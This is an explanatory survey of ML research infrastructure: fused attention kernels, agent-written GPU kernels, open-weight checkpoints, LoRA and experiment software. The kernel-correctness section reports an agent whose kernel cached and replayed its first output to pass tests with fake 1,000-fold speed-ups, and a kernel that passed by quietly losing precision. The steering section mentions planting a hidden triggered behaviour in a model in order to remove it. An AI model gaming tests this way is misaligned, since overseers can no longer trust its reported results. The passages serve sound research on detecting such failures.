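A sequence of N positions has N² scores. For 16,384 positions, that is 268 million scores, which take up 537 megabytes at two bytes each. If d is 64, the queries, keys, values and outputs together take up only 8.4 megabytes. A simple implementation writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for softmax, writes the weights and reads those back to average the values. These four transfers move about 2.1 gigabytes, which takes about 16 times as long as the arithmetic at the peak rates that Schambach and colleagues give for the H100. A layer usually has many attention heads, each with its own scores. With 32 heads, the scores would fill 17 gigabytes.

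FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, fuses the whole attention calculation into one kernel. The kernel processes the keys one block at a time and never stores the full set of scores (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *AVO*). Softmax makes this difficult because it divides each exponential by the sum over all keys, which is not complete until the kernel reaches the last block. FlashAttention therefore keeps running totals and corrects them as it goes.

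Suppose a query has scores 1, 2 and 4, and the corresponding values are 10, 20 and 30. To avoid very large numbers, the kernel subtracts the maximum score so far before it takes exponentials. After the first two scores, the maximum is 2, so the sum of the exponentials is e⁻¹ + e⁰, or 1.368, and the weighted sum of the values is 23.68. The next block contains the score 4, the new maximum, so the kernel multiplies both totals by e⁻², or 0.135. It then adds 1 to the first total and 30 to the second, which gives 1.185 and 33.20. Dividing the second by the first gives 28.02, the same answer as ordinary softmax.

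FlashAttention recomputes the attention scores in the backward pass instead of storing them, much as checkpointing does for whole layers. Its memory use grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically, so a researcher can train on longer sequences with the same GPU.

Researchers waited five years after the transformer's introduction in 2017 for the FlashAttention kernel. Ouyang and colleagues report that adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two years from the chips' release. Kernel specialists might never put that much work into an architecture with fewer users.

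### Why one fixed kernel penalises variants

Researchers often modify attention, for example by letting each word use only earlier words, restricting it to a window of nearby words, or lowering the scores of distant pairs. In FlashAttention, the scores exist only briefly inside the kernel, so a researcher cannot change them from a PyTorch program. The kernel's developers have to add each modification.

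A researcher who needs an unsupported attention variant can use a slower implementation, which may store a full N × N table marking which pairs of tokens to ignore. That brings back much of the memory traffic that FlashAttention avoids. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "software lottery", in which a variant's chances of success depend on whether existing kernels support it.

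Combinations make this worse, because five modifications that can each be on or off give 32 possible kernels. FlashAttention's kernel for generating text supported both grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and ALiBi, which penalises attention between distant tokens. Nobody had optimised the two together, and Dong and colleagues found that the combination ran at about a fifth of the speed it could have reached.

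The same problem affects models for tabular data, which apply attention along both rows and columns. Schambach and colleagues found that FlashAttention-4, a recent version for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, required heads of size 64 or more on a Blackwell B200 and 128 or more on an H100. TabPFNv2 uses heads of size 32 and TabICL uses 16, so neither was supported. Some other kernels required extra copies of the data for one direction of attention, because the values were not next to each other in memory.

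However, the slowdown for a whole model can be modest. When Schambach and colleagues chose the best available kernel for each direction in a version of TabPFN, predictions became 7.4 per cent faster on average and up to about 30 per cent faster on some tables. A difference of that size would rarely decide whether an experiment is feasible, but a model that cannot use any fused kernel on long sequences loses far more speed.

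### Compilers and Triton

Framework compilers can produce some fused kernels automatically. PyTorch's `torch.compile` records the operations in a program, combines those it can and generates GPU code. It can fuse the scaling, addition and ReLU from the earlier example.

Attention is harder for a compiler because it contains two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them, and most compilers optimise one multiplication at a time. To produce FlashAttention, a compiler would also have to derive the algebra of the running totals. Dong and colleagues mention Mirage, a research compiler that can generate the forward pass of attention, but researchers cannot train with its kernels because it lacks the backward pass and protection against very large numbers.

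In Triton, a language and compiler from 2019, the programmer writes the algorithm as operations on small blocks of data, and the compiler handles many of the details, such as how to distribute each block over the GPU's threads. Ouyang and colleagues credit Triton with helping AI researchers write a wide range of fast kernels. Its users still have to understand blocks and memory, so it takes more effort than `torch.compile`, but it covers many more operations. It takes less effort than CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level programming system.

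### FlexAttention

FlexAttention combines a handwritten kernel with a compiler. Dong and colleagues noticed that many variants of attention differ only in how they modify each score before softmax. They wrote Triton templates for the forward pass, the backward pass and text generation, and left a gap in each for the researcher's modification.

The researcher fills the gap with one or two short Python functions. A mask function receives the positions of a query and a key and returns whether the query may use that key. A score function also receives the score and returns a new one. `torch.compile` translates these functions into Triton code, inserts them in the templates and generates the matching backward pass. The table shows some of the variants that Dong and colleagues tested, where q and k are the positions of the query and the key.

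| Variant | Researcher's rule | FlashAttention-2 | FlashAttention-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (only earlier words) | q ≥ k | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | q − k ≤ window size | yes | yes |
| Separate documents in one sequence | same document at q and k | yes | yes |
| ALiBi | add a bias proportional to q − k | yes | no |
| Softcapping (limits large scores) | apply the tanh function to the score | yes | no |
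| Prefix (full attention at the start) | k in the prefix, or q ≥ k | no | no |
| Neighbourhood attention for images | pixel k near pixel q | no | no |

FlashAttention-3, an experimental kernel for newer chips, supported fewer variants than its predecessor. A researcher using ALiBi would have had to give up either ALiBi or the faster kernel. FlexAttention supported every variant in the table and lets researchers combine masks with "and" and "or" instead of writing a new kernel for each combination. It handled optimised versions of neighbourhood attention in fewer than ten lines of code.

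FlexAttention also uses masks to save work. It divides the table of scores into blocks of 128 by 128 and checks each block against the mask before the calculation starts. With 16,384 positions, there are 16,384 blocks. A causal mask lets the kernel skip almost half of them and check individual pairs only in the 128 blocks on the diagonal. With a causal window of 1,024 positions, the kernel needs only about 7 per cent of the blocks.

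Dong and colleagues compared FlexAttention with existing kernels on NVIDIA GPUs. In this table, a value above 1 means that FlexAttention was faster.

| Comparison | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| Causal attention, forward pass, against FlashAttention-2 | 1.00–1.22 |
| Causal attention, backward pass, against FlashAttention-2 | 0.86–1.05 |
| All tested variants that FlashAttention-2 supports | 0.68–1.43 |
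| Unsupported variants, against PyTorch attention with a full mask | 5.49–8.00 |
| Text generation, against FlashAttention's own kernel | 0.93–1.45 |

The last row leaves out ALiBi with grouped-query attention, for which FlexAttention was 5.37 times faster. In a complete training run of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with separate documents in each sequence, FlexAttention increased speed by a factor of more than 2.4. The developers made these measurements themselves, and the largest gains are over slow alternatives. Those comparisons are still relevant for testing new ideas, because researchers would otherwise have used the slow alternatives. FlexAttention can lose up to a third of the speed on supported variants, but it can run new variants five to eight times faster than before.

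The interface limits what researchers can try. Each function receives one score at a time, so it cannot apply a rule that depends on the other scores, such as keeping only the ten highest for each query or mixing the scores of different heads. Softmax is part of the template, so replacing it also requires a new kernel. So does linear attention, a family of methods that avoids calculating a score for every pair. FlexAttention makes many experiments easier, but it may also lead researchers to favour variants that fit its two functions.

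### Kernels written by AI systems

AI systems can now write kernels for operations that no library or template covers. In early 2025, Ouyang and colleagues created KernelBench to measure this ability. In each of its 250 tasks, a language model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster version with the same output. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, another hundred a short sequence of operations, and fifty a complete architecture.

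At first, even the best models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, produced a correct and faster program in fewer than 20 per cent of tasks. When a model was given error messages and timings and could try again, its success rate rose from 12 to 43 per cent on single operations and from 36 to 72 per cent on short sequences, but only from 12 to 18 per cent on complete architectures.

By 2026, coding agents were competing with the best human-written kernels. Chen, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA let an agent work on an attention kernel for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 improved versions. Schambach and colleagues ran eight agents for a day to adapt FlashAttention-4 to tables.

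*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, in which agents wrote a kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer. Such a layer sends each word to a few of many small networks. People set the rules, supplied references and suggested new directions when progress stalled, but did not write or edit the kernel code. The team reports that, in the organisers' evaluation, the kernel was 1.71 times as fast as the baseline from FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels. The best result in the contest's category for agents with human assistance was 1.68 times the baseline speed.

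*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between an agent that plans the kernel's structure and one that writes the code. The paper also tests a plain coding agent given 24 hours and no existing kernel as a guide. The table compares the results of these projects with those of expert-written kernels.

| Project | Operation | Gain over expert kernel |
|---|---|---|
| AVO | Causal attention, against cuDNN | 0.4–3.5% |
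| AVO | Causal attention, against FlashAttention-4 | 5.0–10.5% |
| AVO | GatedDeltaNet (a form of linear attention) | up to 4.1-fold |
| Agents for tables | Attention along columns, more than 256 columns | 11–14% |
| Agents for tables | Attention along rows | none |
| Contest entry | Mixture of experts | 1.71-fold |
| ForgeKernel | 22 tests against expert libraries | 1.6% on average |
| Plain agent in the ForgeKernel study | GatedDeltaNet, forward pass | 82.6% |

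ForgeKernel's main result is a 10 per cent average gain over 29 tests, but seven of those tests compare it with kernels from other AI systems, which it beat by 39.4 per cent on average. The gain over expert libraries was only 1.6 per cent, even though the figures use the best run for each test.

### Do these kernels make new experiments possible?

Most of these projects speed up operations that already had good kernels. A 3.5 per cent gain on standard attention saves money for a company that runs it all day, but it hardly changes which ideas a researcher can test. The largest gains in the table are on GatedDeltaNet and mixture of experts, which are less standard than ordinary attention. Specialists have probably spent less time on the kernels for these operations, so agents had more room to improve them. This suggests agents could help most with operations that nobody has optimised.

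Two results support this idea more directly. After seven days on standard attention, the agent of Chen, Ye and colleagues took 30 more minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, and the new version was up to 7.0 per cent faster than cuDNN's. The plain agent in the ForgeKernel study produced its GatedDeltaNet kernel without an existing one to measure or copy. A researcher with a new operation similarly has a description of the calculation but no fast implementation.

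A researcher also needs much less than a record-breaking kernel. If a new operation runs ten times slower than it could, a kernel at half the best possible speed still makes it five times faster, which may be enough for a fair test. Producing the contest entry's mixture-of-experts kernel took about a billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Few researchers would use that many on one uncertain idea, but a rougher kernel should need far fewer.

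The projects measured kernel speed, not how many new architectures researchers tried as a result. Much of the work also covers only the forward pass, while a training experiment needs a fast backward pass too. ForgeKernel included backward passes, but its gains over expert kernels there were small, at 1.1 per cent for GatedDeltaNet in the first run. The agents also sometimes needed guidance. Luo and colleagues found that their agents kept making small changes after progress had stopped, and sometimes removed useful improvements because of unrelated bugs.

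### Checking that a fast kernel is correct

The usual test runs the new kernel and a slow, trusted version on the same inputs and compares the outputs. KernelBench does this with five random inputs per task. Computers round numbers, and a fused kernel may add them in a different order, so the outputs rarely match exactly and most tests allow small differences.

Agents can pass such tests without solving the problem. Luo and colleagues saw reported speed-ups of more than 1,000-fold from an early kernel that saved its first output and returned it on later runs. The testing program reused the same inputs, so the saved output was always correct. The team then banned this and similar shortcuts in the agents' instructions. Using new inputs for every run would also have exposed the shortcut.

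Loose tolerances can also hide a loss of numerical precision. In one ForgeKernel experiment, a kernel for the backward pass of attention passed the checks on its output and appeared to be 16.2 per cent faster than the expert version, but some or all of that gain came from calculating with less precise numbers. Stricter tests catch more of these cases but can rule out legitimate optimisations. For one of the contest's other operations, the agents had to match the reference exactly, which led them to avoid the GPU's fastest arithmetic units.

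Small errors can also affect one model more than another. Schambach and colleagues tested SageAttention, a human-designed kernel that deliberately uses approximate arithmetic, on two models for tables. It made no significant difference to TabPFN's accuracy but reduced ConTextTab's by about three percentage points. A kernel can therefore pass a test on random numbers and still make a particular model less accurate.

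Such errors are especially hard to notice when the operation is new, because nobody knows how well the correct version should perform. As with mistakes in hand-derived gradients, the researcher may wrongly blame the idea. Before a large run, the researcher can check the fast version against the slow framework version by training a small model with each and seeing whether the losses stay close.

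## Open model checkpoints as starting points for experiments

Fast kernels shorten training, but most teams still cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. When a developer publishes a checkpoint, anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and start an experiment from them. Many developers publish a model's weights but keep the data and training code private, so people usually call these models "open-weight".

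### The arithmetic of pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. According to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), pretraining a leading model takes thousands of GPUs, can last months and costs tens of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning often uses only 10,000 to 100,000 examples and costs a fraction of that.

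A common rule of thumb gives the computation for either phase:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because it works out the loss's sensitivity both to the weights and to the values that each layer received. The rule leaves out the attention scores, and for a mixture-of-experts model it counts only the weights that process each token. Epoch AI multiplies by the same 6 in its estimate of 1.02 × 10²⁴ operations for a DeepSeek model.

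Pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷, 200,000 times fewer. The table converts these figures into time on a single GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100 in practice. It also includes a very small model and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026.

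| Training run | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 17.5 minutes |
| Pretraining 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50 minutes |
| Pretraining 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 6.7 years |
| Pretraining Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 460 years |

Suppose 1,000 teams each fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model 100 times. Together they use 4.2 × 10²² operations, half of what its developer used for pretraining. If each team had to pretrain its own model first, the total would be about 2,000 times as large. Without the checkpoint, a student willing to use a day of GPU time on an idea could never have tested it on a model this size, so the checkpoint widens the range of feasible experiments in the strict sense.

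Starting from a checkpoint also removes the need for some rare skills. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) explains that large training runs require people who can split a model across many chips and repair the run when hardware fails. Academic groups often lack such engineers because one person or a small team usually does doctoral research.

### What a paid interface withholds

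Companies that keep their weights private usually sell access through an interface where the user sends and receives text. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov et al., 2024) points out that such interfaces restrict access to the model's scores and probabilities for each possible next token. It argues that this keeps researchers from understanding methods in depth and makes results harder to reproduce. A provider can also change or withdraw a model without warning, while a downloaded checkpoint stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy.

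Open models helped to make possible research such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train a model on human preferences that uses less computation than the older method. The older method first trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer. DPO instead compares the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy of it assign to a preferred and a rejected answer, then adjusts the model's weights directly. A researcher who sees only the text of the answers can't develop or test a method like this.

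Some providers offer fine-tuning through their interface, but they choose which training methods to offer and keep the resulting weights. Researchers therefore cannot try a new loss function or inspect the fine-tuned model's internals.

### Low-rank adaptation

The 17.5-minute run needs more memory than the 80 gigabytes on a typical H100. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for the optimiser's running averages and a more precise copy of the weight. For 7 billion parameters that comes to 112 gigabytes, plus the layer results that the backward pass needs.

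Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

output = Wx + BAx,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins by behaving exactly like the original.

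The saving comes from describing a large table with few numbers. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives a table with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), so six numbers determine nine. If the column and row have 4,096 numbers each, their 8,192 numbers determine a table of 16.8 million. A rank-8 correction is the sum of eight such tables, so it has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is 256 times fewer.

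A 7-billion-parameter model might have 32 layers with four such matrices in each. Adapting all 128 matrices means training 8.4 million numbers, about 0.12 per cent of the model. Their gradients and optimiser values take about 0.1 gigabytes, so the total memory needed falls from 112 gigabytes to a little over 14, plus the layer results. The saved correction takes 17 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy of the model, so a student can keep hundreds of variants on a laptop.

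LoRA reduces computing time much less than memory use. The software still runs the whole model forward and passes gradients back through every layer. It skips only the gradients for the frozen weights, which cuts the operations per parameter per token from six to about four. LoRA therefore helps mainly by letting people fine-tune models on hardware with too little memory for full fine-tuning.

LoRA's low rank also restricts what the model can learn. A rank-8 correction cannot represent every useful change to a weight matrix, and a task far from anything in the pretraining data may need a higher rank. If fine-tuning fails, the researcher should try raising the rank before concluding that the idea doesn't work.

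### Merging fine-tuned models

Researchers can also combine models without further training. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of several models that started from the same checkpoint. If a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.56 in a version for mathematics and 0.47 in a version for coding, the average of the two versions is 0.515. Another method adds both changes to the original, which gives 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. Researchers hope the merged model keeps some of both skills, but it can be worse than either version when the two tasks need opposite changes to the same weights.

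Averaging the weights of several models depends on their having a shared starting point. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the weights but doesn't change the network's output. Networks trained separately from scratch can differ in this way throughout, so averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Models trained from the same checkpoint usually stay close enough to it for their weights to match up.

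Ten fine-tuned models have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets. Ten of these contain a single model, which leaves 1,013 possible merges, and an eleventh model would roughly double that number. Jones uses the same 2ᴺ count to recover exponential growth from combinations. The limit Weitzman describes also applies, because somebody still has to test the merges. If each test takes ten minutes, testing them all takes about a week on one GPU.

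Choosing the best of so many models also makes its score misleadingly high. Suppose every merge would answer 70 per cent of questions correctly in the long run. On a test with 1,000 questions, the best of 1,013 merges would score almost 75 per cent by luck if their errors were independent. Real merges share parts and make similar mistakes, so the effect should be smaller, but the researcher still needs a second test that was not used to choose the model.

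### Looking inside the model

With the weights, a researcher can record a model's activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and change them while the model runs. In one technique, activation steering, the researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, one that produces a certain behaviour and one that does not. The researcher then averages the activations at one layer for each set and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations in later runs makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes the behaviour less likely.

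Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two experiments that started from open checkpoints and used less than $80 of GPU time. In the first, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that almost eliminated it. They then trained a small network to translate the vector for two other models, a larger Qwen and a Llama with 3 billion parameters. In those models, the behaviour fell from nearly 100 per cent of triggered runs to less than 5 per cent. In the second experiment, researchers moved seven steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The transferred vectors worked about as well as vectors from the larger model.

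These two experiments don't establish Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that methods from small open models carry over reliably to the largest private ones, since the largest model steered had 8 billion parameters. Their paper also comes from a company that argues for a law requiring AI laboratories to release small models, and one of the paper's authors led the first experiment. Still, the low cost puts this kind of work within reach of almost any student with access to the weights.

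### Intermediate checkpoints and open data

A final checkpoint gives little information about how the model came to behave as it does. To study that, researchers need checkpoints from different points during training. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 for this purpose. Pythia has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one from every thousandth step up to 143,000.

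A researcher can test all 154 checkpoints to find out when a model acquires a skill, and whether larger models acquire it earlier. Because the models were trained on the same data in the same order, a difference between two sizes probably comes from the size. Without the checkpoints, the researcher would have to pretrain the models again. The largest was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and repeating that would take about 2.2 × 10²² operations, or 1.7 years on the GPU in the earlier table.

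Intermediate checkpoints also allow controlled experiments on training data. A researcher can go back to step 133,000 of a Pythia model's 143,000 training steps, change the text for the remaining steps and compare the result with the original model. This takes 7 per cent of the computation of a full run. The Pythia team used this method to study gender bias. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones late in training, and the resulting models showed less bias on standard tests.

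Since 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has released the OLMo family of models with their weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and training data. Researchers can search the training data to check whether a model worked out an answer or may have seen it before. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 test problems, and a search finds 30 of the 100 in its training data. If it solved all 30, it solved 50 of the other 70, so its score on unseen problems is 71 per cent. Only the developer can make this correction if the training data is secret.

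Few developers release this much. Eiras and colleagues examined 40 important language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that about as many had open weights as closed weights, but most had closed training data. The pattern had not changed much by September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report in which Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases. None came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source.

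### Evidence from papers and code

The uptake of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is an early example of how researchers respond to an open checkpoint. Besiroglu and colleagues searched all NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2022 for BERT and two of its variants, then checked whether each paper that mentioned them used or studied one. The number of such papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers.

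The count shows that researchers adopted the model, which soon became a standard baseline in language research, but it does not show what they would have studied without it. Some might have worked on other language models, and others might have left the subject. Few could have trained a large model of their own. Besiroglu and colleagues note that even the larger versions of BERT could be too expensive for an academic project to train. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, academic institutions produced only one without outside partners.

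Habibi studied the later release of Meta's language model LLaMA, which Meta made available to researchers, including its pretrained weights, on 24 February 2023. Habibi followed weekly contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for 21 weeks around that date. The sample had about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models, excluding Meta's employees. The comparison group had about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI. Habibi measured each person's activity against their own average before the release.

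In the first week, the language researchers contributed less than before relative to the comparison group, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. Their activity then rose for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi estimates an increase of 40 to 140 per cent, depending on the method and the period. The increase in contributions to public code came mainly from academics, with no clear change among researchers in industry.

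Habibi warns against strong causal claims. Research on language models was growing quickly at the time, and the language researchers' activity was already rising moderately before LLaMA's release. The data also don't show who used LLaMA. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, so Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data ending just before GPT-4's release. The increase was smaller but still statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier trends made little difference.

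These checks make GPT-4 and a simple continuation of earlier growth less likely as explanations. They cannot separate LLaMA's effect from other causes of the interest in language models in early 2023, because programmers outside AI would have shared little of that interest. The study is therefore some evidence that an open checkpoint raises the rate of research, but little evidence that it widens the range of experiments, since GitHub contributions measure the amount of activity and not its variety.

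*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how scientists in all fields use pretrained models, based on 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 such models. The team used a language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the paper only mentioned the cited model, used it as it was, or customised it by fine-tuning or a similar method. Counting every citation as use would have overestimated adoption by 160 per cent over the previous five years. The team also corrected the totals for the classifier's errors.

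The share of all publications that used or customised a pretrained model rose from 0.06 per cent in 2016 to 1.5 per cent in 2024. Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Scientists customised open models in 40 per cent of cases and closed ones in 18 per cent. Trišović and colleagues estimate that scientists customised a model in 20,700 papers in 2023. Very few of those teams could have pretrained a model themselves, so these figures are probably the best available evidence that checkpoints make new experiments feasible.

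The gap between 40 and 18 per cent probably overstates the effect of openness. Many of the open models were small image models, which are easy to fine-tune, while many of the closed ones were very large language models, which people can adapt by writing better instructions. A fairer test would compare open and closed models of the same kind and size. The preference for open models may also be weakening. From 2020 to 2023, use of closed models started from a much lower level but grew by 423 per cent a year, compared with 24 per cent for open models.

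### Choices that a checkpoint fixes in advance

Whoever trained the checkpoint has already chosen the architecture, the pretraining data and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). These are hard to change afterwards. Each token has its own list of weights, so a new tokeniser makes many of those weights useless. If the original tokeniser splits a language into twice as many tokens as necessary, every experiment in that language takes at least twice the computation.

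Architecture experiments are the hardest to run on a checkpoint. Suppose a researcher replaces the attention in a 7-billion-parameter model with a new variant and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. The other weights were trained with the old attention for 2 trillion tokens, so the new variant will probably do worse, even if it would have done better had both models been trained from scratch. The comparison is unfair in much the same way as one between a tuned and an untuned kernel.

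The fair alternative is to pretrain both versions from scratch at a small scale. Two runs with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens each take less than two hours in total on one GPU, if training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. But small models don't always predict how large ones will behave. Checkpoints therefore make it much easier to study what trained models do and how to adapt them, but help far less with finding better ways to pretrain them.

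Secret pretraining data also make fine-tuning results harder to interpret. If a model solves chemistry problems after a short fine-tuning run, it may have learned the method from the new examples, or it may have learned it in pretraining and only started using it after fine-tuning. Without the pretraining data, the researcher can't easily tell which.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are also weaker than the best closed ones. One reason may be that developers are most reluctant to release the models that are furthest ahead. In Habibi's analysis of 86 language models, a ten-point lead over the best open model on a 100-point test of general knowledge was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would release the weights.

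To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in time, analysts find the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score. In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Its research page on the subject, *Open-weight models*, also lists larger gaps for particular skills. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured individual models on another index in December.

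| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
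| Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open model, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The exact lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

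When open models lag closed ones by a few months, a team that wants to study the activations behind a skill only the newest closed models have can't run the experiment until an open model acquires that skill. For narrower tasks, fine-tuning an open model can sometimes close the gap. Habibi mentions two models built on LLaMA, one for mathematics and one for coding, whose developers reported that they came close to GPT-4 or slightly beat it on one test each.

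The lag probably affects few scientists currently. Trišović and colleagues found that the models scientists adopt are typically three to six years old when the resulting paper appears, and that in 2024 nearly three-quarters had fewer than a billion parameters. They suggest that the cost and difficulty of working with larger models may explain this.

A model whose weights are free can still be too large for a researcher to run. The checkpoint of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so holding the weights alone would take twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 chips. On the index in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single GPU, which may be all a student has, scored 23 points below it.

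## Software for running, comparing and repeating experiments

A finding in machine learning usually depends on many training runs. Even with a suitable framework, fast kernels and an open checkpoint, a researcher has to start those runs, record which settings produced which result and score every model in the same way. Research groups use additional software for these tasks.

### Thirty runs, from configuration to archive

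Suppose a student wants to know whether a small language model does worse when each token can attend to the previous 512 tokens instead of 1,024. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) may differ between the two versions, and each run's result depends partly on its random seed. So the student tries both versions with three learning rates and five seeds, which makes 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 runs of 20 minutes each.

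The student first writes a configuration file that lists the values of every setting, and a short program turns the lists into 30 runs. Without this file, the student would have to edit the code before each run and might forget to change a learning rate back. The two versions would then differ in learning rate as well as window, and the student could blame the window for a difference that came from the learning rate.

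A job scheduler such as Slurm, which many university clusters use, holds the runs in a queue and starts each one when a GPU becomes free. Five GPUs finish all 30 in two hours. A student who started the runs by hand would have to come back every 20 minutes. The scheduler also keeps two jobs from taking the same GPU and running out of memory, and it reports the jobs that crash. Without those reports, a student might not notice that three of five runs at a high learning rate crashed, and averaging the other two would make an unstable setting look reliable.

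While a model trains, a tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases records the settings, the versions of the code and data, and the loss at each step. Researchers then don't have to copy numbers into a spreadsheet, where they might credit a score to the wrong version of the code. But if the tracker records only the last commit and not the edits made since, two runs with different code can appear to have used the same version.

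The student then scores the models with a shared evaluation suite, such as EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. The suite supplies the questions, the wording of the prompts and the scoring rules, so the student doesn't need to write code for each test. Small differences in the scoring rules can lead two teams to report different scores for the same model. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "Paris" a log-probability of −2, and gives "New York City" −1 for each of three tokens, or −3 in total. The model's answer is counted as Paris if the rule compares totals, but as New York City if it compares averages per token.

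Finally, the student saves the weights, the logs and each model's answers. If a reader asks whether the short window hurts only on long questions, the student can sort the saved answers by question length without retraining any model. Few researchers publish this material. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite a finding that only 4 per cent of AI studies shared the outcomes of their experiments, such as the label a model gave to each test image. Published material can also disappear. Gundersen and colleagues cite another study, which found that web pages mentioned in paper abstracts had a median lifespan of 9.3 years.

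It is harder to say how much these tools help than what they do. The two hours in the example is a calculated figure, and on a busy cluster jobs may wait in the queue for days. Gundersen and colleagues list many errors that better records could expose, but they do not estimate how often trackers prevent those errors or how many more experiments people complete with a scheduler.

### Stopping weak runs early

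Scheduling software can also decide which runs deserve more time. Suppose a team wants to test 81 combinations of settings and a full run takes 81 epochs, or passes through the training data. Running everything to the end takes 81 × 81 = 6,561 epochs. Successive halving instead gives every setting a short trial, keeps the best and gives the survivors a longer one. The original version keeps half each time, but many teams keep a third:

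| Rung | Settings | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 epochs, about 6 per cent of the full search, even though every survivor restarts from scratch. If survivors continue from their saved weights, the total falls to 297. Restarting can still be worthwhile, because many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A run planned for 81 epochs but stopped after three never reaches that phase, so its score can be misleadingly poor.

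The method works only if early scores predict final ones. Suppose most settings have a loss of 3 + 1/t after t epochs, while one slow starter has a loss of 2.8 + 3/t:

| Epochs | Typical setting | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.80 |
| 9 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
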